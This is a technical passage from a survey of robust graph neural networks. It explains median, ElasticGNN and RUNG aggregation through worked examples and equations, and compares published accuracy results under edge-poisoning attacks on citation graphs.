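In the second case, the neighbours are mixed. Suppose all nodes of classes A and B have the value 0, but a class A node typically has four neighbours with the value 10 and six with the value 0, while a class B node has one and nine. Including the node itself, the means are 3.64 and 0.91, which a classifier can tell apart. Both medians are 0, because the median discards the minority neighbours as if they were outliers and so loses the difference in proportions between the classes.

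More classes make this worse. If each entry of a representation marks one class with a 1, and no class has a majority among the neighbours, the coordinate-wise median is 0 in every entry and does not show which class is most common. The medoid would still pick a neighbour from the most common class. Snap Patents may be close to this case.

According to *Beyond Fixed Depth*, evenly mixed neighbours cancel out when averaged, especially for nodes with many neighbours. Zhu and Lan (2026), in *Graph Representation Learning via Adaptive Expectile Aggregation*, argue that a mean can also miss differences between classes in the spread of neighbours' values. Their aggregate lies at a learned point between the minimum and the maximum, with the mean as a special case.

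Graph diffusion brings back the stronger assumption. Klicpera and colleagues state that GDC relies on homophily and call this an often overlooked limitation. In the first case above, a walk alternates between the two classes, so it ends in the target's own class only after an even number of steps. With $q = 0.15$, this puts about 54% of the weight on the target's own class and 46% on the other. Diffusion thus turns neighbours that all agreed into an almost even mixture, in which a few false edges can determine the median.

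## ElasticGNN: smoothing that tolerates some large differences

ElasticGNN changes the form of a penalty that adds up the differences between linked nodes across the whole graph, whereas medians and medoids change how a single node combines its neighbours' values. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2021) introduced ElasticGNN in *Elastic Graph Neural Networks* so that a network could smooth some parts of a graph more than others. This also helps against attacks, because a false edge usually joins two nodes that differ a lot, and the new penalty tolerates a few large differences.

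### Aggregation as denoising

Suppose that each node has a noisy representation, and that the true representations of linked nodes are similar. Let $S$ be the matrix of noisy representations and $F$ the matrix of cleaned ones. One way to find $F$ is to solve

$$\min_F\ \|F - S\|^2 + c \sum_{(i,j) \in E} \left\| \frac{F_i}{\sqrt{\tilde d_i}} - \frac{F_j}{\sqrt{\tilde d_j}} \right\|^2,$$

where $E$ is the set of edges. The fidelity term $\|F-S\|^2$ keeps each node close to its starting value. The sum over edges makes linked nodes alike, and the number $c$ sets how much that matters. Older methods added a similar penalty to the training loss. Here it applies to the representations inside the network.

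Ma, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified View on Graph Neural Networks as Graph Signal Denoising*, prove that several standard networks solve this problem exactly or approximately. The GCN takes a single step of gradient descent, starting from $F = S$. At that point the fidelity term has zero gradient, and the gradient of the other term is $2c(I - \hat A)S$. With a step size of $1/(2c)$, the step gives

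$$S - (I - \hat A)S = \hat A S,$$

which is the GCN's average over neighbours. A GCN with several layers solves a new denoising problem in each layer, with the previous layer's transformed output as $S$.

APPNP, a model from 2018, takes more steps. It first uses an MLP to predict class scores from each node's own features, and these scores are $S$. It then repeats

$$F^{t+1} = (1-q)\hat A F^t + qS,$$

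usually five or ten times. Ma and colleagues show that each repetition is a gradient step on the same problem, with $c = 1/q - 1$, so $q = 0.1$ corresponds to $c = 9$. If the repetitions continued forever, they would reach the exact solution, in which the weights are a version of the personalised PageRank weights used in graph diffusion. APPNP mixes $S$ back in at every step, so a node never loses its own prediction completely, however many steps the model takes.

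These models are easy to attack because they penalise squared differences between neighbours. The gradient of a squared difference is proportional to the difference, so edges between the most dissimilar nodes have the most influence. On a homophilous graph, these include most of the edges an attacker adds.

One remedy keeps the squares but replaces $c$ with a coefficient for each node. Ma and colleagues learn these coefficients from the variance of the representations around each node. On Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed, after Metattack had altered 5% to 25% of the edges, the accuracy of their model, ADA-UGNN, fell less than that of the GCN, GAT and APPNP. Each edge's weight in ADA-UGNN is proportional to the sum of the coefficients of its two ends, so it depends on both neighbourhoods but not directly on how much the two ends differ.

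### The ElasticGNN objective

ElasticGNN adds a penalty on the differences themselves, without squaring them:

$$\min_F\ \lambda_1 \sum_{(i,j) \in E} \left\| \frac{F_i}{\sqrt{\tilde d_i}} - \frac{F_j}{\sqrt{\tilde d_j}} \right\|_2 + \frac{\lambda_2}{2} \sum_{(i,j) \in E} \left\| \frac{F_i}{\sqrt{\tilde d_i}} - \frac{F_j}{\sqrt{\tilde d_j}} \right\|_2^2 + \frac{1}{2}\|F - S\|^2.$$

The sum multiplied by $\lambda_1$ is the $\ell_{21}$ term. It adds up, over all edges, the Euclidean length of the difference between the two nodes' representations. The sum multiplied by $\lambda_2$ is the $\ell_2$ term, which is the squared penalty from before, and the last term is the fidelity term.

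Liu and colleagues also tried an $\ell_1$ version, which sums the absolute differences in each entry. If the difference across an edge is $(3, 4)$, the $\ell_1$ penalty is 7, the $\ell_{21}$ penalty is 5 and the squared penalty is 25. The $\ell_1$ version treats each entry independently, so two linked nodes might agree exactly on one class score and differ widely on another. The $\ell_{21}$ version penalises the length of the whole difference vector. Once two nodes differ a lot in one entry, a small difference in another adds almost nothing to that length, so the edge tends to have either no difference or a difference in every entry.

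Because of the scaling by $\sqrt{\tilde d_i}$, the penalty on an edge is zero when the scaled representations are equal, so nodes with different degrees can have different representations and no penalty between them. For example, the penalty between a node with 24 neighbours and a node with three is zero when the first node's scores are 2.5 times the second's. This matters little for classification, since multiplying all of a node's scores by the same positive number doesn't change which class scores highest.

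### Why this penalty allows jumps

Suppose two groups of nodes have values that differ by 10, and a path of five edges connects them. The change can happen entirely on one edge or be spread evenly, with a difference of 2 on each edge.

| Where the change happens | Sum of squared differences | Sum of absolute differences |
|---|---|---|
| On one edge | 100 | 10 |
| Evenly over five edges | 20 | 10 |

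The squared penalty strongly favours spreading the change out, which blurs the boundary between the groups. The absolute penalty is the same whether the change is gradual or abrupt, so the outcome depends on the fidelity term, which favours a sharp boundary if the starting values have one.

The two penalties also differ near zero. The gradient of a squared difference shrinks as the difference does, so nothing forces a small difference to close completely. The gradient of an absolute difference stays the same size, so it can push a small difference all the way to zero. The absolute penalty therefore produces a few large jumps and many differences of exactly zero.

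Statisticians knew this from trend filtering, which smooths data with absolute instead of squared penalties. *Trend Filtering on Graphs* (Wang, Sharpnack and colleagues, 2014) extended the method to graphs. One of its lemmas shows that when the penalty is on absolute differences across edges, the solution is constant on each connected piece that remains after deleting every edge with a non-zero difference.

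Their example is a graph of 402 neighbouring census tracts in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, with an artificial signal that has two sharp peaks. A higher-order version of the absolute penalty fitted the peaks and still smoothed the tracts around them. Squared smoothing with the same effective number of parameters, 68, flattened the peaks. With 132, it began to fit the peaks but left the surrounding tracts too rough.

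Liu and colleagues wanted the same behaviour in a graph neural network. ElasticGNN assumes what they call piecewise constant representations, which are the same throughout a region of the graph and change only at a few edges between regions.

### Elastic message passing

Gradient descent doesn't work well on this objective, because the length of a difference has no gradient at zero, where many of the differences should end up. Existing solvers for trend filtering solve another optimisation problem at every step, and it was unclear how to train a network through them. Liu and colleagues instead rewrote the problem with an extra vector for each edge.

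The rewriting uses a simple fact about lengths. For any difference $v$,

$$\lambda_1 \|v\|_2 = \max_{\|z\|_2 \le \lambda_1} z \cdot v.$$

Each edge $e$ gets a vector $z_e$, with the same number of entries as a representation, that acts like a pull between the edge's two ends. The $\ell_{21}$ term limits the length of $z_e$ to $\lambda_1$ however far apart the ends are, whereas the pull from a squared penalty grows with their difference.

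Let $B$ be the matrix with one row per edge for which row $e$ of $BF$ is the scaled difference $F_i/\sqrt{\tilde d_i} - F_j/\sqrt{\tilde d_j}$, and let $Z$ be the matrix with rows $z_e$. The algorithm starts with $F^0 = S$ and $Z^0 = 0$, and each step of elastic message passing computes five things:

$$\begin{aligned}
Y^t &= \gamma S + (1-\gamma)\hat A F^t \\
\bar F^{t+1} &= Y^t - \gamma B^\top Z^t \\
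\bar Z^{t+1} &= Z^t + \beta B \bar F^{t+1} \\
Z_e^{t+1} &= \bar Z_e^{t+1} \cdot \min\left(1,\ \lambda_1 / \|\bar Z_e^{t+1}\|_2\right) \\
F^{t+1} &= Y^t - \gamma B^\top Z^{t+1}
\end{aligned}$$

The line for $Y^t$ is an APPNP step, with $\gamma$ in place of $q$, and handles the squared penalty and the fidelity term. The line for $\bar F^{t+1}$ applies the current pulls to the nodes to give provisional representations. The line for $\bar Z^{t+1}$ computes the differences that remain across the edges, multiplies them by $\beta$, and adds them to the pulls.

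The next line shortens any pull longer than $\lambda_1$ to length $\lambda_1$ and keeps its direction. With $\lambda_1 = 3$, a pull of $(3, 4)$ has length 5 and becomes $(1.8, 2.4)$. The $\ell_1$ version clips each entry separately and would give $(3, 3)$. The last line corrects the provisional result by applying the clipped pulls, instead of the old ones, to $Y^t$.

The step sizes are $\gamma = 1/(1+\lambda_2)$ and $\beta = 1/(2\gamma)$. With $\lambda_2 = 3$, they are 0.25 and 2. Liu and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges to the optimal solution of the objective whenever

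$$\gamma < \frac{2}{1+2\lambda_2} \quad \text{and} \quad \beta \le \frac{2}{3\gamma},$$

and their choices always satisfy both conditions. The proof applies known results for this type of algorithm. These require both parts of the objective to be convex, which holds as long as $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are not negative. The theorem concerns the smoothing of one fixed $S$. It doesn't cover the training of the network or give any guarantee against attacks. In practice, the network takes only five or ten steps, so its output is an approximation of the optimum. The paper's plots show the objective falling during these steps and accuracy rising with the number of steps, with few steps needed for good accuracy.

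Most of the computation in a step is four multiplications by sparse matrices, so it grows in proportion to $md$, where $m$ is the number of edges and $d$ the number of entries in each node's representation. ElasticGNN smooths class scores, as APPNP does, so $d$ is the number of classes. On Cora, with 5,278 edges and seven classes, $Z$ has about 37,000 entries. The smoothing has no learned weights, so training adjusts only the MLP. The user sets $\lambda_1$, $\lambda_2$ and the number of steps.

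### The example node

In the running example, the target and its four genuine neighbours have the value 0, and the $k$ attacking neighbours have the value 10. To see the effect of each penalty separately, leave out the degree scaling and hold the neighbours' values fixed. With only the squared penalty and $\lambda_2 = 1$, the target's new value $f$ minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}f^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(4f^2 + k(f-10)^2\right),$$

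and the solution is $10k/(5+k)$, the plain mean. With only the absolute penalty and $\lambda_1 = 1$, it minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}f^2 + 4|f| + k|f - 10|.$$

Between 0 and 10, the slope of this function is $f + 4 - k$. If $k$ is at most 4, the slope is never negative in this range, so the minimum is at $f = 0$. As $k$ increases from 4 to 14, the minimum is at $f = k - 4$, which reaches 10 when $k = 14$.

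Suppose the algorithm runs for $k = 1$ with $\gamma = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, since the convergence theorem requires a smaller $\beta$ without degree scaling. In the first step, the attacking edge has a difference of 10, which gives a pull of 2. The algorithm clips this pull to 1, so the target moves to 1. The target now differs from its four genuine neighbours, so each of their edges gains a pull of 0.2 in the opposite direction, and the target moves back to 0.2. It reaches 0.04 after the third step and continues towards 0. In the end, each genuine edge has a pull of 0.25, and together they balance the attacking edge. Four genuine edges can balance at most four attacking edges, because no pull can be larger than 1.

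The table compares these results with the median, and with an objective that uses both penalties.

| Attacking neighbours | Squared penalty, $\lambda_2 = 1$ | Median | Absolute penalty, $\lambda_1 = 1$ | Both penalties, $\lambda_1 = \lambda_2 = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.67 | 0 | 0 | 1.17 |
| 3 | 3.75 | 0 | 0 | 3.63 |
| 5 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 1.00 | 5.10 |
| 6 | 5.45 | 10.00 | 2.00 | 5.64 |
| 8 | 6.15 | 10.00 | 4.00 | 6.46 |
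| 14 | 7.37 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 7.89 |

The absolute penalty and the median agree for up to four attackers because the median is the value with the smallest total absolute distance to a set of numbers. *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation* makes this connection and treats the Soft Median as roughly an ElasticGNN with $\lambda_2 = 0$ and the $\ell_1$ penalty.

Beyond four attackers, the fidelity term makes a difference. The median jumps to 10 once the attackers have a majority, while the absolute penalty moves the target by 1 for each further attacker. If the classifier assigns every value above 3 to the other class, the attacker needs three false edges against the plain mean, five against the median and eight against the absolute penalty. The extra protection comes from the target's own prediction, which an attacker who changes edges after training cannot alter. A larger $\lambda_1$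 weakens this protection and brings the result closer to the median. With $\lambda_1 = 3$, the value is 3 at five attackers and reaches 10 at eight.

The experiments set $\lambda_1$ to 3, 6 or 9, but the degree scaling divides each pull by $\sqrt{\tilde d_i}$, so the actual pulls are smaller. For a node with eight neighbours, $\lambda_1 = 3$ gives each edge a maximum pull of 1, as in the example.

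The example looks better than the full model partly because it holds the real neighbours' values fixed. If each real neighbour can adjust its value and has no other edges, the whole group drifts towards the attackers, and the target ends at $k/5$ for $k$ attackers, up to five. One false edge moves the target to 0.2, compared with 2.5 under the squared penalty. RUNG, ElasticGNN's successor, is designed to remove this bias, which is small but grows with each added attacker.

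The squared term is the other complication. With both penalties in the objective, a single attacker moves the target to 1.17, which is not much better than the plain mean, and with five or more attackers the result is slightly worse than the mean. If the attacker's value could grow without limit, the target's value would too, for any $\lambda_1$. The full ElasticGNN objective therefore lacks the median's breakdown point of one half. Its robustness in practice depends on how far apart the class scores are and on the relative size of the two coefficients, and can only be determined by experiment.

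### The 2021 experiments

Liu and colleagues first compared ElasticGNN with undefended networks on seven clean graphs. It was more accurate than the GCN on all of them, by 3.1 points on Cora (82.7% against 79.6%), 2.0 on Citeseer and 1.8 on Pubmed. APPNP is a fairer comparison because it is ElasticGNN with $\lambda_1 = 0$. ElasticGNN beat it by at most 0.6 points and tied with it on one graph. The standard deviations on most of the graphs were over one point, so the new penalty made little difference on clean graphs.

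The attack test used Metattack to alter up to 20% of the edges of Cora, Citeseer, Polblogs and Pubmed before training. Each model trained on 10% of the nodes and was tested on 80%, with results averaged over 10 runs. The node features for Polblogs were identity vectors, as in Wu and colleagues' work. The test also included versions of ElasticGNN with some of the terms removed, with $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ tuned over the values 0, 3, 6 and 9. In the table, "$\ell_2$ only" is the version without the new penalty, and the accuracies are for the 20% attack.

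| Graph | GCN | $\ell_2$ only | ElasticGNN | Gain over GCN | Part of the gain that $\ell_2$ only already has |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 60.0% | 67.7% | 70.5% | 10.5 points | 73% |
| Citeseer | 62.0% | 64.9% | 64.7% | 2.7 points | all of it |
| Polblogs | 51.3% | 65.5% | 77.5% | 26.2 points | 54% |
| Pubmed | 77.4% | 85.8% | 86.4% | 9.0 points | 93% |

Most of the improvement over the GCN therefore comes from a model with an ordinary squared penalty. Like APPNP and unlike the GCN, this model makes a prediction from each node's own features, then smooths the predictions over ten steps, mixing the original prediction back in at each step. On Citeseer and Pubmed, the new penalty adds almost nothing at this budget.

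The new penalty helps most on Polblogs, where it adds 12 points at 20% and 9.8 points at 15%. On Cora it adds 2.8 points at 20% and 5.0 at 15%. These gains are larger than the variation between runs. On Polblogs, the two penalties together reached 77.5%, compared with 68.7% for the $\ell_{21}$ penalty alone and 65.5% for the squared penalty alone. For the example node, by contrast, adding the squared penalty only did harm. One likely reason it helps on Polblogs is that an unlabelled blog has no useful prediction of its own, so the model has to carry information over many edges, which squared smoothing does well.

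The $\ell_{21}$ penalty was usually better than the $\ell_1$ penalty, which treats the class scores separately. On Cora at the 20% budget, the $\ell_{21}$ penalty alone scored 70.3% and the $\ell_1$ penalty alone scored 63.7%. The squared penalty scored 67.7%, so an absolute penalty is not necessarily more robust.

Liu and colleagues also checked that the smoothing behaves as intended. In the last layer, they divided the average difference between linked nodes of different classes by the average difference between linked nodes of the same class. A high ratio means that the model keeps different classes apart while making nodes of the same class alike. They then counted the edges with almost no difference, defined as a scaled difference with a length below 0.1.

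| Graph | Ratio, APPNP | Ratio, ElasticGNN | Edges with almost no difference, APPNP | Edges with almost no difference, ElasticGNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 1.57 | 2.03 | 2% | 37% |
| Citeseer | 1.35 | 1.94 | 16% | 74% |
| Pubmed | 1.43 | 1.79 | 11% | 42% |

As the theory predicts, many differences are near zero and differences between classes are larger, but the separation is modest. On Cora, the average difference across edges between classes is only about twice that across edges within a class. Only 37% of edges have almost no difference, although about 80% join papers of the same class. The comparison with APPNP is also imperfect, because ElasticGNN had $\lambda_2 = 3$ while APPNP's $q = 0.1$ corresponds to $\lambda_2 = 9$. The two models therefore differ in the strength of the squared penalty as well as in whether they include the new one.

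Liu and colleagues do not compare ElasticGNN with other defences. They explain that they wanted to study the effect of the new penalty, and suggest that existing defences could be added to it. ElasticGNN's 70.5% on Cora is close to GNNGuard's 71.4% under the same attack and budget, although the GNNGuard figure comes from a separate experiment by Zhang and Zitnik.

Metattack also chose which edges to change without regard to ElasticGNN. An adaptive attack is harder to build for this model than for most others. *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation* leaves ElasticGNN out of its main adaptive tests because it was unclear how to attack a model that works with a matrix of edges.

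### When most genuine edges are jumps

ElasticGNN needs a weaker form of homophily than the GCN does. Some genuine edges can join different classes without blurring those classes together, as long as each node has more edges within its region than leading out of it. None of the eight graphs in the paper is known for strong heterophily. Three are citation graphs, two link co-authors, two link products that customers buy together, and the last is Polblogs.

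Even on homophilous graphs, some nodes break the assumption of homophily. On Cora, Ma and colleagues found that APPNP correctly classified 90.7% of the test nodes that shared a class with more than half of their neighbours, but only 38.4% of the others. ADA-UGNN, which has a separate coefficient for each node, raised accuracy on the second group only to 40.2%. Ma and colleagues did not test ElasticGNN on these groups, but its pulls would also favour the majority around a node in the second group.

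The extreme case is a graph with two classes where every edge joins nodes of different classes. Suppose one class starts at 0, the other starts at 10, and every node has four neighbours. With $\lambda_1 = 1$ and no squared penalty, each node has four pulls of size 1 towards the other class. The optimal values are 4 and 6, so smoothing removes four-fifths of the difference between the classes, even without an attack. If every node has five or more neighbours, all nodes end at 5 and the classes become identical. The squared penalty with $\lambda_2 = 1$ would give 4.44 and 5.56 with four neighbours, and would never make the classes exactly equal. Closing small gaps completely is useful within a region but harmful here. Training can partly offset this by making the MLP's scores larger, because the size of a pull has a fixed limit.

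Real heterophilous graphs are less regular, but smoothing does similar damage. In tests on Texas, Wisconsin, Cornell and Actor, four graphs where linked nodes mostly belong to different classes, *Cost-Sensitive Neighborhood Aggregation for Heterophilous Graphs* (2026) found that GCN and GAT were roughly 7 to 33 points less accurate than an MLP. *Graph Hopfield Networks* (2026) found that APPNP, the closest relative of ElasticGNN, also did badly on such graphs. The model proposed in that paper did better with a negative smoothing coefficient, which pushes linked nodes apart. ElasticGNN's grid of settings has no negative values, and a negative $\lambda_1$ would make the objective non-convex, so the convergence theorem would no longer apply.

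Averaging can still work on a heterophilous graph if nodes of the same class have similar neighbourhoods, as *Is Homophily a Necessity for Graph Neural Networks?* (2021) argues for the GCN. ElasticGNN is poorly suited to using such patterns because its objective penalises every difference across an edge, however regular the differences are. Using a related type of penalty, Fu, Zhao and Bian (2021), in *p-Laplacian Based Graph Neural Networks*, derive a more flexible smoothing scheme that can also preserve sharp differences between neighbours, and report clear gains over several other networks on heterophilous graphs.

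On a graph where smoothing only does harm, the best setting for ElasticGNN is $\lambda_1 = \lambda_2 = 0$. Then $\gamma = 1$, all the pulls stay at zero, and the output is the MLP's prediction $S$, which doesn't use the graph. The grid includes this setting, so tuning can find it if it gives the best validation accuracy.

In the 2021 experiments, ElasticGNN may have reduced to an MLP on Citeseer with 20% of the edges altered. Four versions have the same accuracy, 64.7%, and the same standard deviation, 0.8. One uses only the $\ell_1$ penalty and another only the $\ell_{21}$ penalty, and the only setting they share is $\lambda_1 = 0$, which turns both into the MLP. If tuning chose that setting, the best way to handle the attack was to ignore the edges. This wouldn't work on Polblogs, because an MLP learns nothing about an unlabelled blog from an identity vector.

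On other graphs, the edges carry some information even though most of them join different classes. *Is Heterophily A Real Nightmare For Graph Neural Networks* (2021) gives homophily ratios of 0.24 for Squirrel and 0.28 for Chameleon, compared with 0.2 for random wiring. In the 2026 benchmark by Ngo and colleagues, poisoning attacks that changed five edges per target made ElasticGNN misclassify up to 57% of the targets on Squirrel.

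## RUNG: giving no weight to neighbours that differ too much

ElasticGNN limits a false edge's influence on a node but never removes it, however much the two ends differ. Hou, Feng, Derr and Liu argue in *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation* that median-type defences share this weakness, and that it explains why they all fail when an attacker adds many edges. Their method, RUNG (robust unbiased aggregation), uses a penalty that stops growing once two nodes differ by more than a threshold, so an edge between such nodes has no influence.

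### The bias of absolute penalties

Statisticians have long known that penalties on absolute values distort large values as well as small ones. In the simplest case, the penalty replaces a number $\theta$ with

$$S_\lambda(\theta) = \text{sign}(\theta)\max(|\theta| - \lambda,\ 0).$$

With $\lambda = 1$, this turns 0.6 into 0, which is useful if small values are noise. It also turns 10 into 9 and 1,000 into 999, and this constant shift is the estimation bias.

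On a graph, each false edge causes a shift of this kind, and the shifts add up. In the running example, with four genuine neighbours at 0 and $k$ attackers at 10, the absolute penalty with $\lambda_1 = 1$ lets each attacker beyond the fourth move the target by 1. Five or eight attackers with the value 1,000 would move the target just as far as they do with the value 10, because the penalty doesn't weaken an edge when the neighbour's value is implausible.

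Medians have the same bias, although the running example doesn't show it because the genuine values are identical. Suppose the genuine values are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, with a median of 0. One attacker at 10 moves the median to 0.5, two move it to 1, three to 1.5 and four to 2. The error stays bounded, as the breakdown point of one half guarantees, but it grows with every false edge.

Hou and colleagues illustrate this with a two-dimensional simulation. They drew genuine points around $(0,0)$ and outliers around $(8,8)$, which made up 10%, 25% or 40% of the total. The plain mean moved far from the centre of the genuine points. The point with the smallest total distance to all the others, a two-dimensional version of the median, moved less, but its error grew with the share of outliers.

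They also connect this bias to TWIRLS, a network from *Graph Neural Networks Inspired by Classical Iterative Algorithms* (2021). TWIRLS derives its edge weights from a penalty, whereas most earlier networks used a hand-picked similarity measure. By default, the penalty is the length of the difference across an edge, so TWIRLS is roughly ElasticGNN without the squared term, solved by a different algorithm. Each edge's weight is one divided by that length. A neighbour ten times as far away gets a tenth of the weight, but its difference is ten times as large, so the two effects cancel out.

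This common structure would explain why Soft Median, TWIRLS and ElasticGNN performed so similarly in a preliminary test on Cora-ML and Citeseer. They were the only defences that clearly improved on the GCN. As the budget grew, all three fell below the accuracy of an MLP. (Attacks on ElasticGNN in this test used edges chosen to fool other models.)

### A penalty that flattens

RUNG keeps the general form of the ElasticGNN objective but drops the squared penalty and changes the other one:

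$$\min_F\ \sum_{(i,j) \in E} \rho_\gamma(y_{ij}) + \lambda \sum_i \|F_i - F_i^{(0)}\|_2^2.$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is the length of the difference between $F_i/\sqrt{d_i}$ and $F_j/\sqrt{d_j}$, $d_i$ is the degree of node $i$, and $F^{(0)}$ holds the class scores that an MLP predicts from each node's own features. The function $\rho_\gamma$ is the minimax concave penalty, which statisticians developed to reduce the bias of absolute penalties:

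$$\rho_\gamma(y) = \begin{cases} y - \dfrac{y^2}{2\gamma} & \text{if } y < \gamma, \\[4pt] \dfrac{\gamma}{2} & \text{if } y \ge \gamma. \end{cases}$$

For small differences, RUNG's penalty is almost the same as the absolute penalty $y$. Its slope, $1 - y/\gamma$, falls steadily and reaches zero at $y = \gamma$, after which the penalty is constant. As $\gamma$ becomes very large, the penalty approaches the absolute penalty.

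The slope is the strength of an edge's pull. To turn this into a weight, compare it with a squared penalty $W y^2$, whose slope is $2Wy$. Setting the two slopes equal gives

$$W = \frac{\rho_\gamma'(y)}{2y} = \max\left(0,\ \frac{1}{2y} - \frac{1}{2\gamma}\right).$$

The table compares these weights and pulls with those of the absolute penalty, for $\gamma = 2$.

| Difference $y$ | Weight, absolute penalty | Pull, absolute penalty | Weight, RUNG | Pull, RUNG |
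|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Unlike GCN-Jaccard, RUNG recomputes its weights in every layer from the current class scores, so an edge can lose its weight in one layer and regain it in a later one if the two nodes' scores have become closer.

### The running example

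Leave out the degree scaling again, hold the neighbours' values fixed, and set $\lambda = 1/2$ and $\gamma = 2$. The target's new value $f$ minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}f^2 + 4\rho_2(|f|) + k\,\rho_2(|f - 10|).$$

At $f = 0$ the attackers are at distance 10, where the penalty is flat, so a small change in $f$ does not affect their terms. Any such change increases the other two terms, so 0 is a local minimum for every $k$.

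The solution at 0 is not always the global minimum. The objective there is $k$, since each of the $k$ false edges has the maximum penalty of 1. Moving to 10 removes those penalties but adds $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 10^2 = 50$ for leaving the starting value and 4 for the genuine edges. The global minimum is therefore at 10 only when $k$ is above 54, whereas eight attackers were enough to push the solution under the absolute penalty past a decision boundary at 3. Even with more than 54 false edges, RUNG would leave the target at 0 because its layers start from the target's own prediction.

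The result depends on $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 12$, an attacker at distance 10 is inside the threshold and has a pull of $1 - 10/12 = 0.17$. The value 0 is then a local minimum only while $k$ is below 24.

An attacker who knows the threshold would look for nodes that differ from the target by less than that. With $\gamma = 2$, a false neighbour with the value 1 has a pull of 0.5, so nine of them overcome the four genuine neighbours and move the target to 1. They can't move it any further, so they can change the prediction for a node close to a decision boundary but not for one far from it. Hou and colleagues found that the edges added by attacks on RUNG had small differences across them.

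The threshold also prevents RUNG from correcting predictions that are confidently wrong, even on a homophilous graph, though it can still correct uncertain ones. Suppose the MLP wrongly gives the target the value 10, while its four genuine neighbours have the value 0. An average over neighbours would correct much of this mistake, but RUNG leaves it in place because all four neighbours differ from the target by more than 2 and are ignored.

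Because of degree scaling, a false edge can affect the target even when the edge has zero weight, since it still raises the target's degree and so changes its scaled value. Suppose the target and its neighbours all have the value 10 and degree 4, so each scaled value is $10/\sqrt{4} = 5$. Twelve false edges raise the target's degree to 16 and lower its scaled value to 2.5. The target's scaled value now differs from each genuine neighbour's by 2.5, above the threshold of 2, so the genuine edges lose their weight too. The damage is limited because the target then keeps its own prediction.

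### The solver and its layers

The new objective is harder to minimise than ElasticGNN's because it is not convex and can have several local minima. RUNG uses iteratively reweighted least squares, a method that replaces a difficult penalty with a series of weighted squared ones. Each step has two parts:

1. Compute the weight $W_{ij}$ of every edge from the current representations.
2. Hold these weights fixed and reduce the squared objective $\sum W_{ij}\,y_{ij}^2 + \lambda\sum\|F_i - F_i^{(0)}\|^2$, where $y_{ij}$ is the scaled difference across the edge.

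This works because the penalty is a concave function of $y^2$, so it never rises above its tangent line. The weighted squared objective, plus a constant, is that tangent at the current representations. It equals the true objective there and is never lower elsewhere, so any step that lowers the squared objective lowers the true one at least as much.

Plain gradient descent on the squared objective needs a step size, and the largest safe one depends on the graph and on weights that change at every step. Newton's method doesn't need a step size, but it would have to invert a matrix with one row and one column per node. Hou and colleagues replace that matrix with a diagonal one, which is trivial to invert. This quasi-Newton step gives each node the value

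$$F_i^{(t+1)} = \frac{\displaystyle\sum_{j \in N(i)} \frac{W_{ij}^{(t)}}{\sqrt{d_i d_j}}F_j^{(t)} + \lambda F_i^{(0)}}{\displaystyle\sum_{j \in N(i)} \frac{W_{ij}^{(t)}}{d_i} + \lambda}.$$

Without the degree scaling, this is a weighted average of the neighbours' current values and the node's own prediction. Suppose the target starts at 1 instead of 0, with four genuine neighbours at 0 and any number of attackers at 10. The genuine neighbours have weight 0.25 each and the attackers have weight 0, so the new value is $0.5/(1 + 0.5) = 0.33$. The target is now closer to the genuine neighbours, so their weights rise to 1.25 each and the next value is 0.09. The step after that moves it to 0.02.

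Each step is one layer of the network. RUNG runs an MLP and then 10 of these layers, which have no learned parameters. With the squared penalty $\rho(y) = y^2$, every weight is 1 and the layer becomes an APPNP step. With the absolute penalty $\rho(y) = y$, the model becomes RUNG-$\ell_1$, which Hou and colleagues use to isolate the effect of the new penalty.

A theorem guarantees that the quasi-Newton step never increases the objective, with no step size to tune. As printed, the theorem requires the weight to be non-decreasing in $y$, but the proof needs it to be non-increasing, as RUNG's weights are. The guarantee is weaker than ElasticGNN's, which is convergence to the optimal solution. RUNG may settle in a local minimum that depends on the MLP's predictions. This dependence partly helps the defence, because an attacker who changes edges after training can't alter the starting point.

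Computing the weights takes time proportional to the number of edges times the number of classes, about the same as the averaging. In tests with different numbers of layers, three to five already gave reasonably good results.

RUNG benefits from keeping the MLP separate from the smoothing. Hou and colleagues also tried RUNG's edge weights in a GCN, which applies a learned matrix between rounds of averaging. This matrix changes the differences between nodes, so an edge that looks suspicious in the first layer may look normal in the second. With 40% of the edges in Cora-ML altered, the GCN version reached 56.5% accuracy, compared with 65.1% for standard RUNG.

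*ProTransformer* (2024) applies the idea to transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Their attention layers also compute a weighted sum. *ProTransformer* replaces this sum with a few reweighting steps that reduce the weight of inputs far from the current estimate, and it can do so in an existing model without further training.

### Adaptive attacks on Cora-ML and Citeseer

Hou and colleagues trained on 80% of the nodes, used 10% for validation and tested on the rest, and averaged the results over five splits. This is far more labelled data than most of the earlier experiments used. They tuned $\gamma$ over 0.5, 1, 2, 3 and 5, and kept the most robust settings that lowered clean accuracy by less than one point. They attacked each defended model after training, using PGD optimised directly against that model.

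The targeted test used attacks on 20 random nodes per split. The budget is a percentage of the target's degree, so at 200% the attacker may change twice as many edges as the node has. The table gives accuracy on the attacked nodes of Cora-ML. TWIRLS-T is a variant of TWIRLS that also drops edges above a threshold.

| Model | No attack | 20% | 50% | 100% | 200% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 72.6% | 72.6% | 72.6% | 72.6% | 72.6% |
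| GCN | 82.7% | 40.7% | 12.0% | 2.7% | 0.0% |
| RobustGCN | 84.6% | 46.0% | 18.0% | 6.0% | 0.0% |
| GCN-Jaccard | 81.3% | 46.0% | 17.3% | 4.7% | 0.7% |
| GNNGuard | 82.7% | 44.0% | 30.7% | 14.0% | 2.0% |
| Soft Median | 80.0% | 72.7% | 62.7% | 46.7% | 8.7% |
| TWIRLS | 83.3% | 71.3% | 60.7% | 36.0% | 12.0% |
| TWIRLS-T | 82.0% | 70.7% | 62.7% | 54.7% | 40.7% |
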